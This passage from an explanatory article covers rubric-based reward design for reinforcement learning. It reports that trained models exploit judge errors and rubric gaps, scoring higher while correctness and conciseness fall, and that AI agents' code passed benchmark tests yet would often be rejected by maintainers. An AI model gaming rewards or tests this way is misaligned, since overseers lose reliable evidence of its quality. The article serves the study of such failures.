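Putting every criterion in a single all-must-pass group also makes training less efficient, because the method learns by comparing eight answers to the same prompt. If a rubric has 20 criteria and the model meets each one 80% of the time, independently, an answer meets all of them about 1.2% of the time. All eight answers then fail on about 91% of prompts, and the model learns nothing from those prompts. In the experiment, about two thirds of the groups of eight answers had identical rewards.

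*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) limits the veto to essential criteria. Its reward falls to zero if an answer fails any of these, or only partly meets two or more. Otherwise the reward is a weighted sum, so the model can still learn from the remaining criteria.

The size of the problem depends on the task. With a weighted sum, appropriateness also fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but it rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing, an improvement the researchers couldn't explain.

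Software tests are an older kind of checklist on which every item must pass. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked the maintainers of three open-source projects to review code changes by AI agents that had passed a benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after an adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had actually merged). Some of the agents' changes were badly written, others broke unrelated code, and some didn't fix the problem, and the tests had missed these faults. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and models newer than those of late 2025 may well do better.

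### What an outside check adds

A bad answer can score well because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric is incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by using a panel of three leading models, each from a different company and none used in training. The paper's reward was a weighted sum, but both causes would also affect a rule that requires an answer to pass every criterion.

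The judge's errors were measured by how often all three panel members disagreed with the judge on criteria it had just started to credit. With a weak judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with a strong one it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was to pass a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. An all-must-pass rule relies on the judge to catch this kind of failure.

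To find gaps in the rubrics, the researchers compared the model trained with the strong judge against the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged the answers without them. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07, while correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on things it should avoid or get right. A better judge couldn't make up for that, although it cut the decline in overall quality by more than half.

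Outside checks can also show when to stop training. In the medical run with the weak judge, the training reward kept rising, but the score on a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) runs such a check every 20 steps, using a stronger judge from another model family to grade the same answers.

The check only works if designers keep it out of the reward. If they train against it, it becomes another judge on the list, and optimization can favor answers that exploit its errors too. Adding it would still improve the list if it doesn't share the other judges' mistake, because a low score from any one judge lowers the minimum.

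The check also has errors of its own. If designers measure the judges against one noisy outside measure, its noise affects the comparison with every judge equally, so it looks just like an error that the judges share. Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two outside measures. Let $e$ be the panel's true error and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ the errors of the two measures. If all three average zero and are uncorrelated, then

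$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e-\eta_1)(e-\eta_2)\big] = \mathbb{E}[e^2]$$

and the noise drops out. In a simulation where the true value was 0.625, this estimate stayed within 0.002 of it at every noise level.

Suitable measures are hard to find outside subjects with checkable answers. Afrin and Shihab tried two learned judges from different model families. The correlation between the judges' rankings was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one judge must be a poor guide to quality on open-ended prompts. Afrin and Shihab's method for certifying a limit on the error gave no useful limit from 80 pairs of answers, even on maths, where the correct answer served as one of the two measures. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.
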